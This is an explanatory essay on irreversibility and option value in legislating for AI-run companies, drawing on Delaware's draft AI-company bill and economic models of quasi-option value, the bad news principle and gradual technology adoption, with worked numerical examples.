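# Irreversibility and option value in choosing institutions for transformative AI

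## What it means for an institution to be irreversible

Option value is the value of being able to choose differently later. The idea comes from economics, where it applies to questions such as whether to log an old forest now or leave it standing until its value is clearer. It has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence. Governments and companies are choosing legal forms and rules for AI before anyone knows how the technology will turn out, and some of these choices may be impossible to undo. According to the option-value argument, when people can expect to learn more and a mistake may be permanent, the ability to change course is worth some sacrifice.

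The US state of Delaware faces a choice of this kind. A draft bill there would let an AI agent, a software system that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision, manage a new type of company. Delaware's corporate law matters well beyond its borders because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Nobody has introduced the bill yet, and it awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Argentina is considering the same step, and President Javier Milei sent a bill to the Senate there in May (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

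Legislators who vote on such a bill do not know what the companies will do, though they have a little evidence. An AI agent called Luna has run a small shop in San Francisco since April 2026 as an experiment, and Quinn describes it deciding on stock and prices and hiring staff. Nobody knows how an agent would manage a freight company or a chemicals supplier, or which applicants Delaware would admit. "We don't really know," Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, said on that point in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

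Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, following the definition in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). A shop with an AI manager falls far short of this, but the rules that states write for such shops may still be in force when far more capable systems arrive. An institution is a lasting body of rules together with the organisations that apply them. A corporate form, such as the limited liability company, is a type of legal entity that a state allows people to set up, with rules on who owns it, manages it and pays its debts. A governance regime is the whole set of laws, agencies and agreements under which developers build and release AI.

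### What undoing costs

"Irreversible" is hard to define because in one sense it applies to everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and that if a government delays an oil project by five years, the oil will not arrive when it otherwise would have. So waiting is irreversible too. Whether an act counts as irreversible also depends on how one describes it. If a state builds a highway in May, nobody can use that land for anything else that May, but the state can tear the highway up later.

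Sunstein avoids this problem by asking what it would cost to reverse an effect, rather than whether people can reverse it. An arrangement's reversal cost is the money, time and political effort needed to undo it and restore the earlier choices, plus the harm already done. An arrangement is irreversible when its reversal cost is so high that in practice nobody will undo it. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree and can change over time. For example, a law may be easy to repeal in its first year but almost impossible to repeal in its twentieth.

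Legal power to reverse a decision is only one part of what reversal requires, and often a small part. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, gives the example of a public service that runs on one company's cloud computers. The state may have every legal right to leave, but it would have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring systems, rebuild the models it has adapted, and retrain staff. A government that cannot do all this without interrupting the service has no practical way to leave.

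Being hard to reverse is not by itself an objection to an institution. The change it makes must also be large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein remarks, but people take no special precautions to prevent it. A regime that irreversibly locked in a good rule for AI safety would be welcome.

Manson (2007) finds that some uses of "irreversible" include a value judgement. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, he distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and examines what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible is only describing it. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible is comparing it with a healthy state that no treatment can restore. An economist usually means that money cannot be recovered. Talk of irreversible institutions seems closest to the medical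 sense, because it presupposes an earlier state worth being able to return to, and people disagree about which states those are. Someone who thinks human managers ran companies badly will not regret their replacement by AI managers, even if it is permanent.

### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable goods

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two worries, which call for different responses.

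One sense of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility. In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot get back. Advertising is a clear example, office equipment is partly irreversible because it resells for much less than it cost, and a bank deposit is fully reversible. An investor who sinks money also loses the chance to wait for better information, and the decision should account for that loss. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore advises regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood to buy an "option" to prevent it later. Keeping an option open can require sacrifices other than money. In an institutional example from Sunstein's 2008 paper, judges who decide a case on narrow grounds remain free to decide the next case differently, but the public has to live with unsettled law.

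The other worry concerns goods that nothing can replace. People who mourn an extinct species think money is the wrong kind of thing to replace it, not that compensation would be expensive. An artificial watercourse is likewise no substitute for a wild river. Sunstein adds that irreplaceable does not mean infinitely valuable, since people routinely trade such goods against others and will pay only so much to save a species. Irreplaceability therefore does not determine how much precaution to take, but it is a reason not to treat the loss like any other.

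Both worries, losing flexibility and losing something irreplaceable, also apply to institutions. Sunstein wrote about the environment in 2008, and *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) extends both ideas to public health and medical practice. A government that comes to depend on a single AI supplier loses flexibility but may not lose anything irreplaceable. If a badly supervised AI system kills people, the deaths are irreplaceable losses even if the government can change the supervision the next day. The option-value argument deals mainly with flexibility. It can justify giving something up to keep a choice open, but it does not establish how much a life or a form of self-government is worth.

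### The rule, the facts and the harm

When a government creates an institution, the legal rule, the facts that people create under the rule, and the resulting harm may each turn out to be permanent. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026) clearly shows that some of these can be permanent when others are not.

On paper, the rule would be easy to undo. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also amend or repeal the chapter on AI companies at any time, and any change would bind existing companies.

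The act's effects would be harder to undo than the act itself. By the time it expired, there would be companies with property, debts and customers. Subject to other state law, the draft gives each company perpetual duration. A decision by the owner or a court order can dissolve a company, but the draft does not list the act's expiry as grounds for dissolution. An owner whose trial has ended must keep performing any continuing duties to customers or find someone else who will. The draft provides some ways to overcome these obstacles. Applicants must submit a plan for winding down and swear that they can shut off the agent, and the official who runs the programme can order a company dissolved for misconduct. Still, each additional company or contract adds to the work of undoing the act's effects and to the number of people who would lose by it.

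Irreversibility also has a psychological side. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on why courts should sometimes halt a public project whose environmental effects officials have not yet studied. Administrators are less likely to destroy a nearly completed project than one they have only begun, and Breyer suspected a deep-seated reluctance to tear down what already stands. A study that arrives after a project is built may therefore change nothing, even if officials have full power to act on it.

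Legislation cannot undo some actions. Once a developer has published the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them. A legislature can later ban the use of those copies and punish people who use them, but it cannot retrieve the copies.

Harm can remain after both the rule and the facts that produced it are gone. Under the Delaware draft, a dissolved company may publish a notice of its dissolution, and people who do not sue within three years of the notice generally lose their claims against it. Those who sue in time can recover only from what the company still holds and what it paid its owner after dissolution. Someone who discovers an injury in the fourth year would generally have lost the claim, the company would be gone, and repealing the act would not help. Even when compensation is paid, it may be inadequate. Sunstein (2018) observes in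 *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some losses count as irreparable because no remedy is enough, or because outsiders can never know whether a remedy is enough.

Distinguishing a rule from its effects matters because arguments for a new institution often consider only whether the rule can be reversed. An expiry date is good evidence that a legislature can prevent further effects, but much weaker evidence that it can undo existing ones. Conversely, a constitutional clause may be nearly impossible to repeal yet harm no one.

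### Four premises

The option-value argument in its modern form goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 asked whether the authorities should preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. Fisher later reduced the argument to three conditions, which Sunstein quotes: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect that the uncertainty will shrink with time, and irreversibility in at least one of the alternatives. When public institutions do the choosing, a further condition needs stating, because the person who learns and the person who decides are often different people. In plain words the premises are these:

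1. Nobody yet knows which arrangement will turn out best.
2. Information that bears on the choice will arrive, either with time or through trying something out.
3. Some of the available arrangements cost much more to undo than others.
4. When the information arrives, somebody will have both the authority and the practical means to act on it.

If all four premises hold, the arrangement that is easier to undo has value beyond its direct benefits. The argument does not show that this value outweighs everything else, and it weakens quickly if a premise fails.

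Uncertainty is the least controversial assumption, since few people on any side of the debate would claim to know what AI systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to keep their options open on AI, assume deep uncertainty about all three.

The premise about learning requires more than the passage of time, and events in 2026 show how little time there may be. The San Francisco shop opened in April. By 2 June, Delaware had a 36-page draft that would make such an agent the legal manager of a company. By November, legislators could look at about seven months of an agent running a real business. Evidence and commitments now both arrive within months. A trial under the Delaware draft may last 24 months, during which the owner may change the agent's abilities and training as long as the summary in the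 company's operating agreement stays accurate. The agent at the end of a trial could therefore be very different from the one the state admitted, and what people learned about the first agent might be out of date.

The argument most often goes wrong in its treatment of unequal reversal costs. Sunstein stresses that in climate policy, as in other choices, every side may carry irreversible losses. Emissions build up in the atmosphere, but the money a country spends on cutting them is also gone for good. Delaware's supporters of AI companies can make a similar point about delay. Writing in Fortune (2026), they argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates a defined target for responsibility and damages, which implies that harm done before the law exists may have no such target. They add that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation also met resistance at first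 and then spread widely. That history supports their case for the form's usefulness, but it ought to worry them about reversibility, because no legislature can easily withdraw a form that thousands of firms have adopted.

The last premise, about the later decision-maker, gets the least attention. Tran splits it into two conditions, that evidence can reach a body with the power to require a correction and that a workable alternative has survived in the meantime. Tran bases these conditions on a review of 72 sources and concedes that the available national indicators leave both largely unmeasured, so the conditions are more a reasonable checklist than a finding. Winter and Bullock make the related assumption that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, and so cannot wait until it arrives to begin.

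The Delaware draft requires the committee that runs the programme to send a final report to every legislator and the governor within six months of the end of the last trial. If the state took the full six months allowed for starting the programme, and a trial ran to the programme's last day, the report could arrive six months after the act had expired. Legislators would have had to decide whether to extend the law before seeing the report.

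## Why the ability to change course has a calculable value

If the four premises hold, the ability to change course has value, and economists have known how to calculate it since the 1970s. The calculation needs two periods, an estimate of what an arrangement would yield in each, and some probabilities. Nobody has reliable estimates of this kind for companies run by AI agents, but an invented example can still show which quantities determine the result. They are not always the ones people argue about.

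### Two meanings of option value

In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod observed that people who may never visit a national park might still pay something to keep it open, in case they want to go one day. Ticket sales do not capture this value. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman formalized it as a kind of insurance, defining option value as what a risk-averse person would pay for guaranteed access on top of the benefit they expect on average. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) reports that economists now generally agree that option value in this sense can be negative. For example, someone who would want to visit only in years when they were well off would pay less than the expected benefit, because they would also owe the fee in lean years.

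When Arrow and Fisher wrote about the redwoods in 1974, they argued that preservation has extra value even to a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk, because information will arrive between one decision and the next. The authorities can act on whatever they discover while the forest stands, but once loggers have cleared it, nobody can use the discovery that it was worth more standing. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value to distinguish it from the older idea. In the same year, Claude Henry published a similar result in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. Its subtitle named the irreversibility effect, which is that a decision-maker who expects to learn should commit less today.

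Economists now define quasi-option value as the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn more before choosing again, minus the value of waiting when they will not. This definition comes from *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which connected the idea to the value of information. Quasi-option value can never be negative, unlike option value in the insurance sense.

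### The calculation in two periods

Suppose a legislature can create a new legal form now, or wait one period and decide then. Once created, the form is permanent. It brings a benefit b in the first period and an uncertain result X in the second, which may be a gain or a loss. Without the form, the result is zero in both periods. Write E[ ] for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and max for the larger of two numbers. The legislature's choices then have these values:

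- Enacting now is worth b + E[X], because the legislature must accept whatever the second period brings.
- Waiting without learning is worth max(0, E[X]). The legislature knows no more in the second period than it did in the first, so it enacts if the average outcome is a gain.
- Waiting and learning is worth E[max(0, X)]. The legislature finds out what X is before it decides, so it enacts if X is a gain and otherwise does nothing.

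Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting:

E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

This difference cannot be negative, because a legislature that learns the truth can still do what it would have done without it. Fisher proves this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the larger of two quantities is at least as large as the larger of their averages. His derivation is also slightly more general, since it allows undeveloped land to yield benefits.

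For example, the new legal form yields 10 in the first period. In the second, it yields either a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 120 with probability 0.4.

| What the legislature does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Enacts the permanent form now | 10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) | 22 |
| Waits and learns nothing | (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) | 12 |
| Waits and learns the truth | (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) | 60 |

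If a legislature ignores the chance to learn, it values enacting now at 22 and waiting at 12, so it enacts. It appears to gain 10 by not waiting, which is the first-period benefit. If it expects to learn the truth, the value of waiting rises to 60, so it waits. The quasi-option value is this increase, 60 − 12 = 48, which equals the avoided loss of 120 multiplied by its probability of 0.4.

Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the mistake of replacing uncertain future benefits with their average and then proceeding as if they would learn nothing more. The average is a good summary for someone who must decide today and can't change the decision later. But it doesn't account for the fact that someone who waits will take the good outcome and decline the bad one.

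The same information is worth 48 to a legislature that has waited and nothing to one that has already enacted the permanent form, because the second legislature can no longer act on it. The whole result comes from this difference and not from risk aversion, since the legislature in the example treats a loss of 120 as exactly cancelling a gain of 120.

The example assumes learning by waiting, meaning that the information arrives whether or not the legislature acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption. If people can learn about the new legal form only by trying it, they learn nothing by waiting and the 48 disappears.

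### Adding a way back

So far the legislature has had to choose between a permanent law and no law. Suppose it can also enact a version that a later legislature could repeal at a reversal cost of c. If the form turns out well, the legislature keeps it and gets 100. If the form turns out badly, the legislature repeals it and loses c instead of 120. The repealable version is therefore worth

10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × c) = 70 − 0.4c

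Waiting is worth 60, so the repealable version is better than waiting whenever c is below 25. The repealable version is worth 66 if repeal costs 10. It is worth 70 if repeal costs nothing, because the legislature gets the first-period benefit and can still use everything it learns.

The repealable version loses value gradually as the reversal cost rises. At c = 60, it is worth 46, which is less than waiting but more than twice as much as the permanent version. At c = 120, repeal costs as much as the harm it would prevent, and the repealable version is worth 22, the same as the permanent one. Above that, the legislature would not repeal, so the power to do so would be worthless.

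The argument therefore supports keeping the cost of reversal low rather than inaction. In the example, waiting is better only when acting is permanent or the cost of repeal, c, is high. Someone who wants the new legal form sooner can answer the option-value argument by lowering c, without disputing the probability of failure.

That answer depends on an honest estimate of c, which must include injuries before repeal and the cost of winding up companies and moving their customers elsewhere. The estimate must also account for how likely the later legislature is to repeal a failed law. Writing a sunset clause or a pilot into a bill might keep c below 25, but does not guarantee it.

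A similar result holds for firms that adopt AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The best choice depends on the share of later technical progress that a system installed today could absorb without a large new outlay. If that share is low, the prospect of faster progress can make it wiser to wait, because the firm would be paying for a system that will soon be out of date. If the share is above a threshold, installing the system at once is better than either a pilot or waiting. Tewari works at an investment firm, and the result comes from a theoretical model rather than observation, but the reasoning is the same as for c, in that a system that is cheap to upgrade is a smaller commitment.

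### Why a positive expected value is not enough

A project's net present value is its expected returns, with later returns discounted, minus its cost. Business schools teach that a firm should invest if this value is above zero. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that the threshold should be higher than zero when the firm can postpone an investment but cannot undo it.

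Economists compare the chance to invest with a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. The option is worth money even before anyone uses it, because the holder can let it lapse if the share price falls. Using it means giving up the chance to wait and see what happens. Similarly, a firm that builds a factory pays for the factory and gives up the option of building it later or not at all. The expected returns have to cover both the cost of the factory and the value of that lost option.

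Fisher sets out a basic version of their model, in which a factory makes one widget per period forever and the widget price rises or falls in the next period and then stays there. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 today, the price next year will be 150 or 50 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building today brings in 100 immediately, and the average income of 100 a year from then on is worth 1,000 today. The expected returns of 1,100 exceed the cost by 100, so the simple rule favors building.

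If the firm waits a year, it will know the price. If the price is 150, the factory will be worth 1,650 and the firm will build it for a profit of 650. If the price is 50, the factory will be worth 550 and the firm won't build it. An even chance of making 650 a year from now is worth about 295 today, almost three times the gain from building immediately. Building immediately would be the better choice only if the factory cost about 640 or less, so that expected returns were at least 1.7 times the cost.

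The premium can be larger in more realistic models. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let both the returns and the cost of a project vary continuously. In their simulations, under reasonable assumptions about firms, it was best to wait until benefits were twice the investment cost. That figure depends on how much business returns fluctuate, so there is no reason to think a law's expected benefits should also be double its costs. But for laws too, expected benefits slightly above costs are a weak reason to do something permanent.

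Under the simple rule, the legislature should enact the permanent form because it is worth 22. But waiting and learning is worth 60, so the legislature should enact the permanent form now only if it is worth more than 60. If the second-period outcomes stayed the same, the first-period benefit would have to be above 48 instead of 10.

Dixit and Pindyck also use the term "option value", and for some years economists disagreed about whether they meant the same thing as Arrow and Fisher. Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003), Mensink and Requate found flaws in his proof. Dixit and Pindyck measure how much better off a decision-maker is when able to wait than when forced to choose now or never. In the example this is 60 − 22 = 38, whereas Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is 48.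 The gap of 10 is the first-period benefit that the legislature gives up by waiting. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (2004), Aslaksen and Synnestvedt showed that the measures can agree, for example when someone who expected no news would have left the project alone anyway.

The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value does not by itself mean that waiting is right. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Learning the return before investing is always worth something, so the quasi-option value is positive. But waiting also delays the return, so it is better than investing now only if the decision-maker values a benefit in the next period at more than two-thirds of the same benefit today. A less patient decision-maker should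 invest now.

Traeger shows how to avoid this error. Acting now is better than waiting only if the project's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to carry out the project later without learning anything. In the legislature's case, that sum is 48 + 12 = 60. If the first-period benefit were 40, enacting now would be worth 52, which is more than the quasi-option value of 48 but less than 60, so waiting would still be better. This comparison is unnecessary with Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which is 38 in the legislature's case, because waiting is better than acting now whenever that value is above zero.

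### The bad news principle

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, came to the same problem while trying to explain why business investment swings so much between boom and slump. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), an investor decides in each period whether to commit to a project for good or wait for more information, and waiting makes the project more expensive. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

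The two-period model gives the same rule. The legislature should wait if E[max(0, X)] is greater than b + E[X]. Subtracting E[X] from both sides leaves the expected loss on the left, with every gain counted as zero, so the legislature should wait if the expected loss is greater than b. In the example, the expected loss from the permanent form is 0.4 × 120 = 48 and delay loses b = 10, so the legislature should wait. The same comparison gives the threshold for the repealable version. A mistake there loses only c, so the legislature should enact it if 0.4c is less than 10, which is true when c is below 25.

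The gain of 100 no longer appears in the comparison. In the version of his paper published in 1983, Bernanke called this the bad news principle. With current returns held fixed, an investor's willingness to commit now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is, and not on how good the good news might be.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, gives the clearest explanation of why this counterintuitive principle is right. One firm enters a market today, and another enters only once good news has arrived. After the good news, both collect the same profits, so the size of those profits cancels out of the comparison. The firms differ only in what happens before then, and in whether they are stuck in the market if the good news never comes.

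If the good outcome in the legislature's case were 1,000 instead of 100, enacting now would be worth 10 + 600 − 48 = 562 and waiting would be worth 600, so waiting would still be better by 38. A much more modest legal form also yields 10 in the first period, but then either gains 30 with probability 0.6 or loses 20 with probability 0.4. Enacting it now is worth 10 + 18 − 8 = 20 and waiting is worth 18, so the legislature should enact this form now, even though it should postpone the one worth 562. Bernanke notes that such cases are easy to construct, and concludes that net present value is an unreliable test for an irreversible commitment.

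Maoz also concludes that a regulation that reduces only the highest profits makes a project less valuable but need not change when a firm should enter the market, because those profits never affected the timing.

In the debate over AI companies, predictions of enormous benefits therefore bear on whether to enact a permanent form at all, but mostly not on whether to enact it now or later. To justify acting now, supporters have to show that delay itself causes large losses, or that the bad outcomes are unlikely, mild or easy to undo. The argument in Fortune that an autonomous system can do harm before the law provides anyone to hold responsible is relevant to timing, because it identifies a loss from delay. The principle also assumes that the good outcome will still be available in full after a wait. If delay shrinks it, the lost part counts as a loss from delay, and the size of the good outcome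 then also affects when to act.

The value of new evidence depends on how much evidence people already have. Bernanke illustrates this with an urn in which white marbles stand for favourable observations and black marbles for unfavourable ones. The investor's estimate of success is the share of white marbles. With three white marbles out of five, the estimate is 60%, and one more observation moves it to 67% or 50%. With 60 out of 100, one more observation moves it by less than one percentage point. In his model, an investor with fewer marbles makes a smaller irreversible investment even when the estimate is the same. Legislators who have seen a single AI agent run a single shop have very few observations, so they have reason to expect to learn a lot from the next few, provided these come soon. Bernanke also points out that uncertainty that will not shrink soon does not affect the decision.

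His model also explains why people may rationally choose none of several attractive options. After energy exporters form a cartel, for example, firms in an importing country must choose between machines that use a lot of energy and ones that save it. They cannot convert one type into the other and do not know how long the cartel will last. Investment can collapse for a while even though buying machines looks better than keeping the money. A government choosing between two permanent regimes for AI may be in a similar position. It may be confident that some regime is better than none and still be right to put off choosing, if it expects to find out soon which one suits the technology and if the delay does not do too much harm.

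### Laws as investments

Legislators face many of the same decisions about timing as a firm deciding when to build a factory. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat adopting a law as an investment, with an immediate cost and benefits expected over time. The cost of making the law is sunk because the legislature cannot recover it if the rule proves ineffective or undesirable. The option is the freedom to postpone adopting a new rule or revising an old one. The benefits are uncertain because the rule may not work or social and economic change may make it obsolete.

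According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, lawmakers in this model delay to the extent that lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. A new legal form for AI companies plausibly meets the last two conditions, because there are few such companies today and may be many later. It is much less clear whether the legal environment is becoming more certain, because the technology keeps changing.

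Suppose drafting and passing the law has a sunk cost of k. Enacting now is then worth 22 − k, and waiting is worth 60 − 0.6k, because the legislature pays k only if it learns that the form will succeed. The advantage of waiting grows from 38 to 38 + 0.4k. For the repealable version, the highest acceptable reversal cost falls from 25 to 25 − k, because a legislature that repeals the law also loses the k it spent passing it.

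For AI companies, though, k, the expense of legislating, is probably the smallest of the irreversible costs. Delaware's draft is already written, and undoing the companies, contracts and injuries that would follow enactment would be much harder than paying for the drafting was. Applying the model to such institutions therefore means counting the whole reversal cost as part of the investment, because counting only the expense of legislating would make almost any bill look safe to try.

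Parisi and colleagues extend their basic model in two ways that weaken the case for waiting. In one extension, the legislature can learn from putting the law into effect immediately, so early enactment also yields information. The other allows for political time preference, meaning that legislators may care more about early results than the public does. In the base example, legislators who gave second-period results a fifth of the weight of first-period results would value enactment at 10 + (0.2 × 12) = 12.4 and waiting at 0.2 × 60 = 12. They would enact the permanent form, although waiting is far better for anyone who weights the two periods equally. Legislators facing an election might behave this way even if they fully understood the bill.

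The timing of a law also changes what other people do. In Fagan and Khan's own model, lawmakers prepare for a crisis that may arrive at any time, and citizens can invest in support of the policy. A government that builds a sea wall too early, for example, may put it in the wrong place, make it too low, or find that the area never needed one. But if people expect the wall to come too late, they will not invest in the land behind it. Both effects could arise with AI laws. Insurers and auditors might develop services for AI companies if they expect a law soon, but might not bother if it is many years away. An early law would encourage these investments before anyone knew whether its rules were right.

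Legislators can also make a law more flexible through its wording. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats a law's imprecision as a form of flexibility with its own value. A specific rule might require a human to approve every payment above a fixed sum, whereas a general standard might require supervision appropriate to the risk. In a fast-changing field, lawmakers gain information by waiting, but they don't need to wait as long if the law is less precise. A general standard can adapt to agents that nobody had imagined when it was passed. But it gives companies less guidance, and they may find out what supervision was appropriate only after something has gone wrong.

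## When waiting teaches little or has permanent costs of its own

In the legislature's case, enacting the permanent form was worth 22, waiting without learning was worth 12, and waiting to learn the truth was worth 60. The 60 depends on the generous assumptions that the evidence is always right, that it arrives even if nobody tries the new form, and that the legislature can still enact the form afterwards. Any of these assumptions may fail for AI, and waiting then loses much or all of its advantage.

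### Relaxing the assumptions

Suppose the evidence is sometimes wrong. After one period, experts forecast whether the form will succeed or fail, and they are right with probability a in either case. The legislature enacts the form only if they forecast success. It then collects the gain of 100 in a share a of the cases where the form would succeed, and suffers the loss of 120 in a share 1 − a of the cases where it would fail. Waiting is worth

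(0.6 × a × 100) − (0.4 × (1 − a) × 120) = 108a − 48

This is more than 22 only if a is above about 0.65. Experts who are right 60% of the time raise the value of waiting from 12 to 16.8, which is not enough to justify waiting. If they are right less than about 56% of the time, a legislature that has waited should ignore them.

Unreliable evidence also makes the repealable version a little less attractive, because the legislature will sometimes repeal a form that would have succeeded. If the experts are right 80% of the time, the reversal cost must be below about 23, instead of 25, for the repealable version to be better than waiting.

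Next, suppose people can learn about the form only by trying it. Waiting is then worth 12, so even the permanent form is better, although nobody can act on what they learn from it. The repealable version is better still, because the legislature can use evidence from the trial to decide whether to repeal it.

Learning by acting can justify trying a form even when adopting it permanently would have no expected benefit. If success and failure were equally likely, the permanent form would be worth 10 + 50 − 60 = 0. Waiting would also be worth 0, because a legislature that learned nothing would never enact the form. But a version that cost 20 to repeal would be worth 10 + 50 − 10 = 50.

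Finally, suppose the evidence is perfect and arrives by itself, but the chance to act disappears with probability q. A political majority may end, or another jurisdiction may attract the companies first. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − q), which is less than the 22 from enacting now once q is above about 0.63. Laws that restrain AI face the same problem. Winter and Bullock warn that governments may act only after meaningful governance is no longer possible. Less reliable evidence lowers the threshold for q. If the experts are right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 38.4 before counting the risk of losing the opportunity, and a 43% risk is enough to make enacting now better.

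### When better information favours doing more now

The irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of better information should reduce an early commitment, does not hold in every model. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Larry Epstein, 1980) works out when it does. The condition depends on J(x, p), the best result the decision-maker can achieve later, given an early commitment x and later beliefs p about the state of the world. Better information makes those later beliefs more spread out, because the decision-maker will end up more confident one way or the other. The decision-maker should therefore commit less today if the marginal value of commitment, ∂J/∂x, is a concave function of beliefs, and more if it is convex. If it is neither, the prospect of better information can either raise or lower the best early commitment.

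The legislature's choice meets the condition for committing less. If it has already enacted the permanent form, the later result changes by E[X] − max(0, E[X]), which is the smaller of E[X] and zero. This change is zero if the legislature is optimistic and negative if it is pessimistic. Better information spreads out the legislature's possible later beliefs, which can lower the average change but never raise it, so better information never strengthens the case for the permanent form.

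The condition can fail when an early commitment makes later information more useful. For example, a government that sets up an inspection agency cannot recover the money, but it can later respond to news it would otherwise have to ignore. If it expects a lot of news, it may have reason to build a larger agency now.

Attitudes to risk can also change the answer. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, consider a society that consumes something possibly harmful, whose damage builds up while scientists work out how bad it is. A society that will know more can adjust its later consumption to the facts, so it has less reason to hold back today. But it also faces larger swings in what it may have to give up later, and may want a cushion against them. They find that the prospect of better science should reduce consumption today only if absolute prudence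 is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For a utility function u, that means

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the kind economists use most, this requires a coefficient below 1. Studies of climate policy often assume 1 or more. Above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a hazard, and on how quickly scientists will understand it, and still disagree about early restraint. This matters mainly for questions of degree, such as how many AI-managed companies to allow, and less for an all-or-nothing choice like the legislature's.

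### Permanent costs on both sides

In climate policy, emissions are hard to reverse, which favours cutting them early. But the money spent on cutting them is also hard to recover, which favours waiting in case warming turns out to be mild.

Charles Kolstad's *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) modelled the permanence of emissions together with the sunk investment in reducing them, and found that the sunk investment had the stronger effect. The permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if a government that later receives bad news would want to remove more gas than it can. In Kolstad's model, such a government could usually respond well enough by sharply reducing its later emissions. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) then showed that even a simple model of warming does not meet Epstein's condition, so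 the prospect of better climate science does not by itself favour stricter limits now.

Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, also found that greater uncertainty usually favours waiting. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to the cost of a whole path of lower emissions, while waiting another month adds only one month of emissions.

That asymmetry plausibly holds for AI harms that grow gradually. If the number of poorly supervised AI companies is growing, for example, another month of delay adds a few more. The asymmetry fails if the whole loss can occur within a month, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Pindyck's result therefore gives little support for waiting to regulate sudden, permanent harms.

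### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the first economic models of how quickly a society should adopt a technology like AI. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors then cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

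Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but people become more confident with each year that passes without one. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain today is greater than

(chance of a disaster now) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being trapped)

This is another form of Bernanke's rule. Sectors with little potential for harm meet the test early, and more dangerous ones meet it only as confidence grows. Adoption is therefore gradual and usually speeds up later.

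In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

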